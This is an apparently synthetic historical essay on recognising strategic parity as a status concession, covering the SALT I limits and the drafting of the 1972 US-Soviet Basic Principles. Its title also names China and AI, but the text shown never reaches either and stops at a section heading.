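# Recognition of Strategic Parity as a Status Concession: SALT I, the 1972 Basic Principles, and the Case of China and AI

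## What is strategic parity, and how can recognising it be a concession?

Strategic parity is a rough balance of long-range nuclear forces in which neither side can disarm the other by striking first. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it at the end of the 1960s, after a long period of American superiority. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met in Moscow and signed two arms agreements, together known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the Basic Principles, a declaration that committed their governments to deal with each other as equals. The summit was a high point of détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension from about 1969 to 1979.

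The Moscow documents limited weapons and also acknowledged in writing that the United States now had a nuclear peer in the Soviet Union. Such an acknowledgement doesn't change either side's arsenal, but one government may want it badly and the other may be reluctant to give it, so the two can bargain over it.

### Parity, status and recognition

*SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's history of the period, defines strategic parity as a condition in which each superpower's arsenal is so large that, even after a devastating first strike, the surviving weapons could do the attacker unacceptable damage. This does not require equal numbers of weapons. If one country has 2,000 missiles and its rival has 1,000, the smaller force deters as surely as the larger one, provided that 200 of its missiles would survive the worst surprise attack and 200 are enough to wreck the attacker's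 cities.

Status is a state's rank in the eyes of other states, which is distinct from its power. In *Status in World Politics*, Paul, Larson and Wohlforth define it as collective beliefs about where a state stands on attributes that states value, such as wealth, coercive capability, culture and diplomatic clout. Counting weapons is therefore not enough to establish a state's status, which depends on what other governments perceive and what they think their neighbours perceive. Status is also relative, so a state can rank high only if others rank lower.

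Recognition is an act or statement by which one state accepts the rank another claims. It usually takes a visible form, such as a summit, a state visit, or a seat in an exclusive body or a small group that handles a common problem. Paul and his co-editors cite, among other examples, Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong in Beijing, which marked China's arrival as the third power in a triangle with Washington and Moscow, and the 2005 nuclear agreement between the United States and India. Washington had to abandon its strict policy against the spread of nuclear weapons in order to accept India as a nuclear-armed state. A government makes a status concession when it grants recognition in a negotiation, hoping for agreement or restraint in return.

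Equal forces and equal treatment are therefore separate, and a state can have one without the other. After the Second World War, France and the Republic of China (now on Taiwan) obtained vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. As Paul and colleagues observe, it was enough that the existing great powers treated them as great powers; their material strength did not earn them the seats. The Soviet Union was close to the opposite case in the 1960s, when its forces were catching up but American leaders still spoke of the need for superiority.

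### The Soviet build-up, 1962 to 1969

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and compelled Moscow to withdraw them. U.S. Department of Defense historians attribute the outcome to America's decisive superiority in strategic forces and its stronger conventional forces around the island. The Soviet government then began a concerted build-up, mainly of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that could reach one superpower from the other's territory.

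American estimates show how fast the Soviet missile force grew. US intelligence put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964, according to a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. By 1968 there were about 900, according to a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from K. Wayne Smith of the National Security Council staff. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016) summarises the memorandum. Smith correctly expected the Soviet force to overtake the American one by 1970, with between 1,100 and 1,500 launchers. Time's *Nixon's World*, an article on the president's foreign policy report of February 1971, listed 1,440 Soviet ICBMs and 1,054 American ones. The American total was the same as in 1969.

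ICBM counts alone overstate the Soviet position. In 1969 the United States also had 656 missiles on submarines and 576 bombers, and Smith did not expect Soviet missile submarines to match the American ones until the mid-1970s. Parity in 1969 was therefore rough, with the Soviet Union gaining the lead in ICBMs but trailing in missile submarines. The official historians nonetheless agree that it had arrived. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its documents on national security policy describes it as surprising news for Nixon when he took office in January 1969, eight years after he had left the vice-presidency. According to the Pentagon's historians, his administration decided to take part in arms talks on the basis that parity had arrived. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

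The Nixon administration had trouble naming the new situation from its first week. At a press conference on 27 January 1969, a reporter asked what superiority could mean when each side could already destroy the other. Nixon (1969), in *The President's News Conference*, said he preferred "sufficiency" to either "superiority" or "parity". He argued that parity did not guarantee peace, because wars tend to happen when each side thinks it has a chance of winning, and that talk of superiority put the other side "in an inferior position" and so spurred its arms race.

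According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, the Kremlin would not negotiate on terms that acknowledged American superiority, while sceptics of arms control in Washington would revolt if the administration dropped superiority as a goal. The word "sufficiency" let Nixon stop claiming the lead without announcing that he had given it up. The administration's statement of the policy, which appears as the University of Groningen's *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, also required American forces to be of a number and type that Moscow could not reasonably take for preparations to disarm it. The administration had therefore accepted the military substance of parity some time before any American president signed a statement of equality.

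### Why a government can trade recognition

A government can acknowledge another as its equal by holding a summit, signing a text or dropping a word from its speeches, all without changing its forces. The United States was also badly placed to regain superiority in 1969. According to the Office of the Historian, Nixon's defence plans ran into a worsening economy and a tightening federal budget. Acknowledging parity therefore meant giving up a claim to superiority more than giving up military capability.

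The Soviet Union could build missiles without anyone's consent, but it needed other states to acknowledge its parity. According to Paul and colleagues, status is expressed through the voluntary deference of others, and the most powerful states have the most say in who receives it. Acknowledgement from the United States therefore mattered more than acknowledgement from any other state, and Moscow could not get an equivalent elsewhere.

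The giver, however, loses its place alone at the top. First place is the clearest example of a positional good, something whose value depends on how few others have it. Status is only partly positional. The political scientist David Lake, a critic of status research who contributed a chapter to the same volume, points out that status can also work like club membership. A new state does not make existing states any less sovereign, and a middle power can become a great power without displacing an existing one.

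The Soviet Union had held a permanent seat on the Security Council since 1945, and nobody disputed that it was a great power. The open question was its standing relative to the United States. Admitting it to the ranks of the great powers would have required Washington to give up little, but recognising it as an equal meant giving up sole possession of first place. The history of Imperial Germany also suggests that a state's demands may not stop at recognition as a great power. After unification in 1871 and the industrial growth that followed, German leaders were no longer content to be one great power among several. They wanted to be at least Britain's equal, and this ambition led to a naval race.

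How far a government can concede rank in part is disputed. Wang (2018), in *The Political Logic of Status Competition*, a thesis on Chinese policy in the 1960s and 1970s, treats status as in theory indivisible, so a state must press its whole claim or abandon it, and leaders who have pressed it in public find it hard to back down. But a state can rank higher in one field than in another. The Soviet Union had a formidable military but a weak economic and technological base, and the United States could accept it as an equal in nuclear weapons while remaining far ahead in wealth. A concession confined to one field gives up less, but it leaves room for later disputes because the state receiving it may believe it has been granted equality in every field.

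The timing is also difficult, because the giver delivers recognition in full on the day of signature, while any restraint in return comes over years. And a state that has already built its way to parity may regard the recognition as overdue and feel that it owes nothing in return.

### How lower-ranked states pursue rank

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) uses social identity theory, from social psychology, to explain why a government would want recognition enough to give something up for it. According to the theory, people derive part of their sense of themselves from the groups they belong to, so they want their own group to be distinctive and to compare well with others. The political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko extend this to nations, and argue that a state ranked below the leader has a choice of strategies.

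A state seeking higher status can imitate the leader, adopting its institutions and practices in the hope of joining its circle. This strategy is known in the theory as social mobility, and Larson and Shevchenko's *Quest for Status* includes Catherine the Great's attempts to westernise Russia among its cases. The state can instead try to equal or outdo the leader in the field where the leader claims superiority. Because that field is largely military and economic power, this strategy, social competition, often looks like ordinary geopolitical rivalry, with arms races and struggles over spheres of influence. A third strategy, social creativity, is to seek rank on a different dimension. Their earlier article *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003) interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy of 1985 to 1991 as social creativity. On this reading, the Soviet Union could still claim greatness as the promoter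 of principles for a new world order while it cut back its commitments and accommodated the West.

The Soviet missile programme after the Cuban crisis closely fits the second strategy. American superiority rested on long-range nuclear forces, and Moscow set out to match them. A communist government that presented itself as the alternative to the American system could hardly imitate that system.

The theory suggests that if a rival competes because it wants standing, the leading state may be able to make the competition less necessary by granting that standing directly. In *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief about China and Russia after the Cold War, Larson and Shevchenko recommend formal summits, strategic dialogues and partnerships, partly because these symbolise that the participants are political equals. They expect states to take on more responsibility when doing so raises their prestige.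 The Moscow summit of 1972, held long before anyone had written the theory down, was a gesture of this type, as was the declaration signed there.

The theory classifies behaviour better than it predicts it, since nearly any foreign policy can be matched to one of the three strategies after the event. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) makes the related argument that existing theories of status cannot explain why Russia has sought it more aggressively than China. The article proposes that rising and declining states differ in the risks they will take for status and in how useful they think more of it would be. If this is right, what satisfied Moscow in 1972 might not have continued to satisfy it, because the Soviet Union was gaining militarily in 1969.

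The political scientist William Wohlforth gives a more troubling reason for doubt. In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, he argues that people value relative standing for its own sake, and that the distribution of power affects how much trouble this causes. When one state is far ahead, the ranking is clear and the others have little reason to contest it, but when the leading states are nearly level, the ranking is ambiguous, which leads to dissatisfaction and clashes. If he is right, the arrival of parity was dangerous in itself. A declaration of equality might calm matters by settling the ranking, or it might confirm that either state could now reach first place.

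Wohlforth is more hopeful about recognition in his later work, *Status Dilemmas and Interstate Conflict* (2014). States find it hard to signal what rank they want and to read what others will grant, and officials tell different audiences different things. This creates what he calls a status dilemma, in which two states may come into conflict even though each would be content with its rank if it could estimate that rank accurately. A clear public statement can repair this kind of conflict, but it does not help when the two sides understand each other well and want incompatible things.

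### Telling a claim to status from a claim to power

A serious objection to all of this work is that missiles bring security and bargaining strength as well as rank, so a government that wants only security and bargaining strength will behave much like one that wants to be honoured. The older realist school in international relations therefore treated prestige as little more than a reflection of military strength. Measurement does not settle the matter. Analysts can compare economies and armies fairly directly, as the research firm NSI (2019) notes in a paper on great powers, but status is harder to observe. Researchers use proxies such as the number of embassies in a capital or of state visits, and strong states tend to score well on those anyway.

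American officials were unsure even of the build-up's military purpose. In a passage from his 1971 report, which appears as the University of Groningen's *The strategic balance*, Nixon acknowledged that the past year had brought no definitive answer to whether the Soviet Union wanted only the ability to retaliate or wanted forces that could destroy much of the American deterrent.

The usual reply is that status and power differ often enough to study separately. France's seat on the Security Council, for example, gives it a higher rank than its strength would. Within a single negotiation, an investigator can look for places where seeking status and seeking power would lead to different conduct. A government that cares only about power should be indifferent to a phrase that changes no deployment, and should not give up anything of military value to obtain it. If a government's negotiators fight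 for such a phrase, or accept worse terms on weapons in exchange for it, status is the more likely motive. Private records are better evidence of this than public speeches, because a leader who wants a military advantage has good reason to talk in public about fairness and respect.

Even that test can mislead because, as Wang argues, leaders may seek great-power status as a route to security. When other states defer to a great power, they respect its core claims, and it gains room to act. On this view, a Soviet negotiator who fought for the word "equality" might have been pursuing safety. Recognition can still be a bargaining chip, but what the receiver expects from it depends on why he wants it. A leader who values the honour itself may be satisfied with the ceremony, but one who values the deference that ought to follow will watch whether Washington consults him in the next crisis, and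 will feel cheated if it does not.

The US-Soviet relationship is at least a suitable case for studying status. William Thompson, the other critic whom Paul and colleagues invited into their volume, objects to extending the study of status beyond great powers' rivalry over position, but the events of 1969 to 1972 were part of such a rivalry. Three questions remain: what the United States granted in 1972, in launcher numbers and in words; how much this mattered to Moscow compared with the limits on weapons; and what the United States gained in return.

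## What did SALT I make equal, and what did it leave unequal?

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972, but only the ABM Treaty set equal limits for both countries. The Interim Agreement froze two missile forces of different sizes and did not limit some categories of nuclear weapons at all.

### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty prohibited both governments from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each. The State Department (1972) set out the supporting rules in its letter submitting the agreements to Nixon. A site could extend 150 kilometres from its centre, and the centres of a country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The treaty also restricted radars and prohibited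 defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It had no expiry date, but either government could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided its supreme interests were in jeopardy.

The identical allowances covered different systems. The Soviet Union already had 64 launchers around Moscow, while the United States was building a site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, to protect ICBMs. Both could keep these, but the United States had to abandon a second such site it had begun in Montana. Each country also gained the right to build the kind of site that only the other had started, but neither had used it by 1973, according to testimony and analysis collected in NATO's *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence* (1973). Congress had refused to authorise a defence of Washington, and there was no clear evidence that the Soviet Union had decided to defend a missile field.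 A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site each.

The political scientist William Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, doubted that equal limits on missile defences gave the two sides equal protection. He had advised the American delegation while working at the Pentagon, and he testified against the agreements in the Senate. He argued that Moscow's defences could also cover some 300 Soviet ICBM launchers near the city, whereas a site around Washington would not protect any American missiles. But the Soviet Union could have no more than 100 interceptors around Moscow, against an American force of 1,710 missiles, so the advantage cannot have been large.

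### The Interim Agreement

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both governments from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. It contains no total for either country's ICBMs. The usual figures, 1,054 American launchers and about 1,618 Soviet ones, come from the State Department's letter, in which officials described the Soviet number as an estimate.

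Other Western counts support the estimate. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* counted 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers in service on 1 October 1972. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, in extracts that NATO circulated, listed another 25 large and 66 smaller silos under construction, for a total of exactly 1,618. All of these figures probably come from American intelligence, so the match is weaker support than independent counts would provide.

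The submarine limits are written in a Protocol to the agreement. The United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. (The U.S. Department of Defense's historians give the American ceiling as 744, which does not match the Protocol.) Neither country was at its ceiling in 1972. The United States started from 656 launchers and the Soviet Union from 740, and each had to retire an older launcher for every new one it added. The United States could reach 710 by giving up its 54 Titan ICBMs. To reach 950, the Soviet Union would have had to retire all 209 launchers for its oldest ICBMs, the SS-7 and SS-8, and one launcher from an old submarine.

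Adding 1,618 to 950 overstates the Soviet total that the agreement allowed, because the sum includes launchers that the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle. In March 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the Senate the correct maximums of 1,710 American launchers and 2,359 Soviet ones.

The two sides disagreed even on the Soviet starting point. American intelligence estimated that Moscow had 42 modern missile submarines in service or under construction in mid-1972. Soviet officials claimed 48, because shipyards were making large sections of further boats elsewhere. Washington seems to have accepted the Soviet count over its own, as the figure of 740 launchers appears to be based on it. About 30 of those launchers were on older submarines, and 42 boats with 16 missile tubes each could not have carried the other 710.

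The agreement also barred both countries from converting silos for light or older ICBMs into silos for modern heavy ICBMs. This rule affected them unequally because the Soviet Union had 313 silos for modern heavy missiles, finished or under construction, and the United States had none. The rule therefore gave Moscow a monopoly for five years. The missiles were SS-9s, which worried Nixon more than the overall growth in Soviet numbers, according to the foreign policy report that the University of Groningen reproduces. American negotiators could not get the Soviets to agree on a definition of "heavy", so they put their own on record, but it did not bind the Soviet Union.

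The inequality in ICBMs came from the date of the freeze. In November 1969, as Van Cleave pointed out, the two countries had about the same number of ICBM launchers, and a freeze then would have preserved an American lead in missiles overall. By May 1972 the Soviet ICBM force was more than 50 percent larger than the American one. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a "holding action", meant to complement the ABM Treaty and give negotiators time to reach a more comprehensive agreement.

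### What the agreements did not limit

The Interim Agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. It also left out British and French nuclear forces and American forward-based systems, meaning nuclear-capable aircraft in or near Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory. On the Soviet side, it left out medium-range missiles that could hit Western Europe but not the United States.

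Washington's reasons appear in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), talking points for defending the agreements. The attribution to Kissinger's office comes from the private website that transcribed the notes, but their figures match the official ones. They list about 450 American B-52s and about 190 Soviet heavy bombers. Bombers stayed out of the agreement largely because Moscow wanted to count every American weapon that could reach Soviet territory, including tactical aircraft in Europe. Leaving bombers out let Washington keep its lead of more than two to one and avoid bargaining over aircraft stationed abroad to defend its allies. Moscow dropped its demand to include those aircraft for the time being, but it kept its medium-range missiles free of limits and obtained the higher launcher numbers.

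The two governments discussed limits on MIRVs (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target). Washington proposed limits on testing and deployment, which it considered the easiest activities to verify. Moscow proposed limits on production and deployment but rejected the on-site inspections that American officials thought necessary to verify them. Each proposal suited the government that made it. The United States began deploying three-warhead Minuteman III missiles in 1970, while the Soviet Union still had no proven MIRV in early 1973. A test ban would have kept Soviet engineers from mastering the technology, while a production ban would have stopped the American programme and let Soviet tests continue. Without any limit, the United States could keep deploying MIRVs and the Soviet Union could try to catch up.

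British and French submarines stayed outside the limits because the United States refused to count another country's forces as its own. The Soviet Union accepted this only with a formal reservation, which became part of the dispute over equal security.

Washington accepted the gap in launchers because it could not close it soon. According to Kissinger's office, the United States did not intend to build more land-based missiles, and its next submarine could not be ready before 1978. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 by 1977. Kissinger's office therefore recommended comparing the agreement with what would have happened without one.

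Van Cleave rejected that comparison. After years of official forecasts that Soviet ICBM construction would soon level off, the administration now predicted that the Soviet Union would otherwise build 1,000 more in five years. The evidence on ICBMs largely supports him. A paper in CIA files cites Nixon's statement that the Soviet Union had added only 80 in the past year, compared with 256 the year before. Kissinger's office conceded that Moscow might not have intended to exceed its existing numbers. However, the Soviet submarine programme was still running at full speed, and the ceiling of 62 boats probably prevented some further construction.

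### Counting the arsenals of 1972

Submarines with the same number of launchers could attack very different numbers of targets. An American submarine armed with Poseidon missiles and a Soviet Yankee-class submarine each had 16 launchers, so they were equal under the agreement. But each Poseidon could carry ten separately aimed warheads and each Soviet missile carried one, so the American submarine could attack 160 targets and the Soviet submarine 16.

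The table compares the two arsenals as a whole. The launcher totals are Moorer's and include launchers under construction. The totals for all delivery vehicles add heavy bomber figures from Kissinger's office. The row for vehicles in service uses the CIA's count of 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers, 516 submarine launchers and 195 bombers and tankers. The warhead figures are Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's, from the paper in CIA files. The figures for throw-weight, the payload that missiles can lift, cover only ICBMs. They come from a briefing given after the agreement was in place, recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

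| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, including those under construction | 1,710 | 2,358 | Soviet Union |
| All delivery vehicles, including those under construction | about 2,160 | about 2,550 | Soviet Union |
| All delivery vehicles in service | about 2,160 | about 2,240 | Nearly level |
| Warheads, mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | United States |
| ICBM throw-weight | about 2 million pounds | about 8 million pounds | Soviet Union |

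It can be unclear how large a lead is, as well as which side has it. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* put the Soviet advantage in missile throw-weight at up to 120 per cent, far less than the four-to-one ratio for ICBMs. Neither figure includes bombers, where the United States was ahead.

The comparison of explosive power also depends on the measure. Moorer testified that the Soviet Union far surpassed the United States in total megatons, but Kissinger's office claimed American superiority in equivalent megatonnage. Both claims can be true because the area a warhead destroys grows more slowly than its yield. Equivalent megatonnage corrects for this by raising each warhead's yield to the power of two-thirds, so an eight-megaton warhead counts as 4 and eight one-megaton warheads count as 8. The correction favours an arsenal of many small warheads, such as the American one.

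American officials and commentators chose between these measures partly according to what they feared. The physical chemist Paul Doty said in Time's article that hawks argued from throw-weight and doves from warheads. The number of warheads indicates what a force can do now, while throw-weight indicates how many warheads it could carry once its engineers have mastered MIRVs. Moorer expected the United States to keep its lead in warheads for about five years, but warned that the Soviet Union could narrow it within the terms of the agreement. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, thought even the existing lead was worth little. He told Kissinger that Poseidon's warheads were too weak and inaccurate to destroy missile silos.

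The Pentagon's historians explain the higher Soviet launcher ceiling as compensation for American advantages in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. But nobody had a formula for converting accuracy into launchers, so calling the two forces equal required a political judgement that the Soviet lead in launchers made up for the American advantages. That judgement could go out of date, because the agreement fixed the launcher numbers for five years but did nothing to preserve the American lead in warheads.

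Laird warned in February 1972 that a substantial Soviet lead in missile submarines could have a "tremendous effect" on American foreign policy. Three months later, Nixon signed a Protocol that allowed the Soviet Union 62 missile submarines and the United States 44. Other governments could already see that the Soviet Union had more launchers, but Van Cleave argued that if Congress consented to the gap, the United States would be giving it a "stamp of approval". The administration could answer that its warhead lead was just as visible. Still, he identified a concession separate from the launchers, because Washington was formally accepting a Soviet lead that it had previously only observed.

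### Equal security and the forward-based systems

Soviet negotiators worked from a principle of equal security, which held that limits should offset every threat a side faces, not only match the two arsenals. The American side wanted to match numbers of comparable weapons. The difference was clear in the case of forward-based systems, which mattered a great deal under the Soviet principle but hardly at all under the American approach.

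The two sides disagreed about what "strategic" meant. Moscow wanted it to cover any weapon that could strike the other country's territory. By that definition, an American aircraft in West Germany was strategic, but a Soviet medium-range missile aimed at West Germany was not, since it could not reach the United States. Washington wanted to limit only weapons of intercontinental range, which would exclude both. In Moscow's view, this ignored American weapons that could destroy Soviet cities as surely as an ICBM. American officials replied that the aircraft were there to protect allies whom Soviet missiles threatened.

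Each definition favoured the government that proposed it, though the American one could also disadvantage the United States. The CIA included 120 SS-11 launchers in its total of Soviet ICBMs because their missiles could reach the United States, even though they might have been intended for European targets.

The dispute held up the talks from the start. According to Van Cleave, the United States offered two comprehensive schemes in the spring of 1970, one with limits on MIRVs and the other with reductions in offensive forces, but the Soviet Union showed interest in neither. On 4 August the United States made a new proposal, which press reports described as equal ceilings at about the existing level. The Soviet Union did not take this up either, and kept pressing for a definition that would include the forward-based aircraft.

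Van Cleave concluded that Moscow had no interest in equality, and the rapid growth of the Soviet force over the next two years supports that explanation. But a Soviet government that believed in equal security would also have refused equal ceilings on intercontinental weapons, because the United States would still have had its aircraft as an additional advantage. The public record he relied on is not enough to determine which motive was stronger.

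In May 1971 the two governments got around the deadlock by agreeing to concentrate on a treaty limiting missile defences, which Moscow had wanted to negotiate separately, and to add "certain measures" on offensive weapons. The Soviet side then agreed to leave forward-based systems out of the Interim Agreement.

The Soviet Union continued to hold that British and French submarines should count toward the Western total. On 17 May 1972, nine days before the signing, the head of its delegation, Vladimir Semenov, formally stated that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers while the agreement lasted. The United States had 41 of those boats and 656 of the launchers, which left nine boats and 144 launchers for Britain and France. If the allies built more, the Soviet Union would claim the right to a corresponding increase. Semenov added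 that the Soviet ceiling only partly compensated for the imbalance, and that later talks should deal with the American submarine bases abroad.

His statement did not surprise Washington. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had given Kissinger the text of instructions from Moscow that included the demand about bases, and on the day of the statement Kissinger (1972) sent it to the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith. Smith rejected Semenov's reasoning on 24 May. On 26 May Semenov repeated his statement, Smith repeated his rejection, and their leaders signed the agreement.

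The two governments accepted the figure of 62 submarines but disagreed about what it meant. Moscow treated it as partial compensation for allied submarines and American forward bases, while Washington denied that it owed any compensation. The Soviet complaint had a factual basis, and American officials knew it. Kissinger's office listed those bases among the reasons the smaller American submarine force could still cover more targets.

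Because the Interim Agreement stated that its terms would not prejudice later negotiations, both sides could reopen the question. The Senate demanded equal numbers in any future treaty, and President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974. In the autumn of 1972, however, American officials still expected Moscow to raise the forward-based systems again. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's historians, the officials considered four responses, ranging from refusing to discuss these systems until the two sides had settled the intercontinental forces to offering token measures. One option was to argue that any limit on the aircraft must also cover the equivalent Soviet weapons that threatened American forces and bases. Kissinger was wary even of that argument because it would come close to admitting that such weapons belonged in the talks.

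## How did the 1972 Basic Principles put equality into words?

The Soviet principle of equal security, which had delayed the arms talks, also appeared in the first draft of the Basic Principles. Brezhnev gave Kissinger that draft in Moscow on 21 April 1972 and signed the final version there with Nixon on 29 May. The final version kept the word "equality" but dropped the phrase "equal security".

### The Moscow meeting of 21 April

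Kissinger had flown to Moscow in secret to prepare the summit and to press for Soviet help over Vietnam, where the North had begun a major offensive on 30 March. According to the American record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 21 April, he raised the subject of equality himself, before he had seen the Soviet draft. Explaining why earlier summits had achieved so little, he said that Americans had perhaps felt they had to deal with Moscow from superior strength, but that this was in the past. Brezhnev answered that dealing from a position of strength was a complete waste of time.

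Kissinger then told him that the United States was approaching the Soviet Union as a complete equal, with "no pretense of a position of strength". He also offered "complete reciprocity", meaning that any agreement must serve both countries' interests, because the Soviets had to want to keep it.

Nothing in the signed declaration acknowledges Soviet standing so directly. But Kissinger had a reason to begin with a flattering assurance, because later in the conversation he warned that a North Vietnamese victory would leave Nixon unable to make concessions in Moscow, if he could come at all.

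Brezhnev produced his draft, titled "Foundations of Mutual Relations", at the end of the meeting. It had twelve articles and came with an unofficial English translation. He called it a considered proposal of the Soviet government and the Communist Party's Central Committee. He said Kissinger was welcome to strengthen it, but joked that if Kissinger weakened it, Moscow would announce that he had spoiled its very fine draft. Kissinger promised to study the draft "with great sympathy" and to give his preliminary reactions before he left Moscow.

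### Whom the White House kept out

Kissinger brought Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Winston Lord of the National Security Council staff to the meeting. No one from the State Department attended, including Secretary of State William Rogers. Brezhnev joked that he would get rid of the Soviet Foreign Ministry if Kissinger would get rid of the State Department, and Kissinger replied that Washington had made more progress on this than Moscow had. Kissinger also promised that the discussions would never leave the White House and that only Nixon would see them.

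The following day Brezhnev took Kissinger aside. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 22 April, he said that Rogers and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would have gone on talking for two months.

Excluding Rogers was normal by then. As the Office of the Historian explains, Nixon had set up a secret channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007) presents both governments' records of it. After one meeting, Dobrynin reported to Moscow that he was in a "unique situation", since the president's assistant was secretly telling a foreign ambassador what the secretary of state did and did not know. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published the remark.

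The State Department did help draft the summit communiqué, a separate and longer document describing what the leaders had discussed. Kissinger and Gromyko edited it line by line in the Kremlin in late May, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that session lists Martin Hillenbrand, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, among those present. When Gromyko asked for a reference to the "inviolability" of European borders, Kissinger objected that the word would rule out even peaceful discussion of a territorial question. Hillenbrand confirmed this when Kissinger turned to him, and the Americans looked for a paraphrase. No State Department specialist had been in the room on 21 April to raise the same kind of question about "peaceful coexistence" or "equal security".

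### What changed between the draft and the final text

*Superpower Diplomacy*, an article on the reference site American Foreign Relations, repeats a common account that the Soviet Union drafted the declaration and the United States accepted it "without significant changes". Readers can check this because the Soviet draft survives in translation with the record of 21 April, and the American Presidency Project has published the final version as *Text of the "Basic Principles of Relations"*.

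Eleven of the twelve Soviet articles have recognisable counterparts in the final text. The final text omits the other article, which promised proper working conditions for each other's embassies. Both versions provide for further arms limits, with general and complete disarmament as the ultimate aim, and for regular exchanges of views, including meetings between the two leaders. The articles on trade, science and culture changed little except in their English wording. The negotiators added one wholly new article, the third, and inserted new sentences into several others.

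| Subject | Soviet draft, 21 April | Final text, 29 May |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of relations | Peaceful coexistence as the "sole acceptable and essential basis" | "No alternative" to peaceful coexistence in the nuclear age |
| Military clashes | Both will act so "as not to allow a military collision" | Both will "do their utmost" to avoid confrontations and prevent nuclear war |
| Settling differences | By negotiation and peaceful means | The same, with restraint, reciprocity and mutual accommodation |
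| Security | "Equal security", to be recognised and implemented | Recognition of security interests "based on the principle of equality" |
| Unilateral advantage | No mention | Seeking it at the other's expense is inconsistent with the declaration's aims |
| Responsibility for peace | No mention | A "special responsibility", which other permanent members of the Security Council share |
| Special rights in world affairs | Neither country claims them or accepts anyone else's claim | The same, with the sovereign equality of all states |
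| Joint bodies | No mention | Joint commissions wherever feasible |
| Embassies | Proper conditions for each other's missions | No mention |

The change to the security clause mattered most for the arms talks, where Moscow had used equal security to argue for counting the forward-based systems. Had Nixon signed the draft wording, Soviet negotiators could have cited it against the American delegation in the next round. On 22 April, Brezhnev had already told Kissinger privately that American air bases would have to come up when the two countries took further steps to reduce arms, and Kissinger replied that this had always been foreseen.

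In the final text, the two governments recognise each other's security interests on the basis of equality but set no rule for measuring it. The text also omits the word "implementation", which the draft had applied to equal security. Washington had avoided the Soviet formula, but a Soviet negotiator could still argue that a country within range of hostile bases on several sides was not getting equality.

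The sentence on unilateral advantage covers efforts made "directly or indirectly", but the declaration does not define an advantage. Arming a client state, keeping a fleet near the other country's coast or building a new missile might each count. The two governments could therefore agree to the sentence while disagreeing about which actions it covered, and the crises of the next few years exposed that disagreement.

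Other revisions softened the Soviet draft. It had committed the two countries to act "unswervingly" and guaranteed that they would not allow a military collision. The final text promises only their best efforts to avoid one. The final preamble also refers to reducing tensions rather than promoting détente.

The common account is therefore right about the declaration's origin and most of its articles, but wrong about the passages on security, restraint and responsibility, which changed a good deal in five weeks. Those passages mattered most for rank and for how the two governments would behave in a crisis.

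### Who proposed the additions?

Neither the record of 21 April nor that of the private talk on 22 April shows who wrote the new passages. The passages' wording and the two governments' interests offer some clues.

The change to "equal security" was almost certainly American, since Moscow had defended that principle throughout the arms talks and had no reason to weaken it. The words "restraint" and "reciprocity" are probably American as well. They do not appear in the Soviet draft, and on 21 April Kissinger spoke of complete reciprocity and said that where the two countries differed they could "exercise restraint and keep our differences within limits".

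The sentence on unilateral advantage immediately follows the one on reciprocity and expresses much the same idea, so the same person may have written both. This is weaker evidence, because the sentence also suited Moscow, which had complained for years about American attempts to negotiate from strength and could easily have proposed it.

The source of the article on special responsibility is harder to guess. The People's Republic of China had taken China's seat on the Security Council in October 1971, so the article's reference to the other permanent members included Beijing as well as America's allies Britain and France. Nixon had visited China in February and had good reason to avoid appearing to make a private arrangement with Moscow. But the Soviet government also cared about its reputation among other states, and its draft already contained reassurances for third countries.

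The sentence on the sovereign equality of all states repeats a phrase from the United Nations Charter, which both governments invoked in the preamble to the Basic Principles. American officials could have cited it to criticize the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Soviet officials could have cited it to criticize the American war in Vietnam. Its wording does not show who proposed it.

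### Disclaiming special rights in a document for two

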